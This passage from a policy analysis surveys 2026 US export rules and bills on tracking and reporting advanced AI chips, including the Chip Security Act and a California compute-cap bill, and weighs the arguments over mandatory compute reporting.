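A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt from this second requirement, but exporters must report those sales. The government will therefore learn about some of the chips that American hyperscalers install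 abroad, but the rule does not cover their far larger fleets at home.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could consist of inspections, statements by the company or location signals. The bill would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip security bills that might become part of the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

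Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would produce related information by requiring AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the federal government every year. A site with 32,000 H100s would fall just below that threshold if the bill counted only IT power, but would exceed it, at around 60 megawatts, if the bill also counted cooling and other losses.

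A California bill goes much further. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Large AI developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. Supplier revenue would be almost useless for checking that cap, because a developer could move chips from serving customers to research without buying more.

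### Arguments over mandatory reporting

The case for mandatory reporting is that governments already make decisions that depend on these numbers. The top of Epoch's range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom, and a policy that makes sense at one end may not at the other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers have to check who their customers are. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar argument about military use when the committee advanced the Chip Security Act.

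Companies object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets. Anyone who knew how much Google paid Broadcom and how many chips it received could calculate the price per chip, which would help Google's competitors and Broadcom's other customers in negotiations. Confidential reports to a government agency would reduce this risk but not remove it. The export figures released in November 2026 named individual buyers, including Tencent with 150,000 chips and Alibaba with 75,000. Publishing only totals, or publishing after a delay, would protect companies better.

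A quarterly report by customer and chip type should be cheap, because suppliers already keep invoices and delivery records. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the H200 rule would add only about 28 hours of paperwork a year on its main application form, although that leaves out the cost of laboratory tests and security measures. Location checks would require engineering work, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, though according to Newsroom America they put nothing in writing.

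A cheap measure can also be too weak to work. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The government would also have up to a year to impose the bill's main requirement.

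Reporting also creates security risks. A registry that lists the location of every large cluster would help spies and saboteurs, and software that reports a chip's location gives attackers another way to break in. Satellite surveys have already made many of the largest sites public, so the added risk is greatest for smaller sites and for details of what each building contains. An authority could reduce this risk by collecting each site's region instead of its address, but inspectors would still need the address.

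The objection about state power is harder to answer. A government that knows where every chip is and who uses it can ration compute, favour some companies or put pressure on others. The California bill would combine detailed reporting with the power to limit development. Its supporters would see that combination as the purpose, since a cap has little effect if nobody can check it. Independent verification and high thresholds would limit how many companies a government could watch closely, but they would not stop a later government from using the same records for something else.
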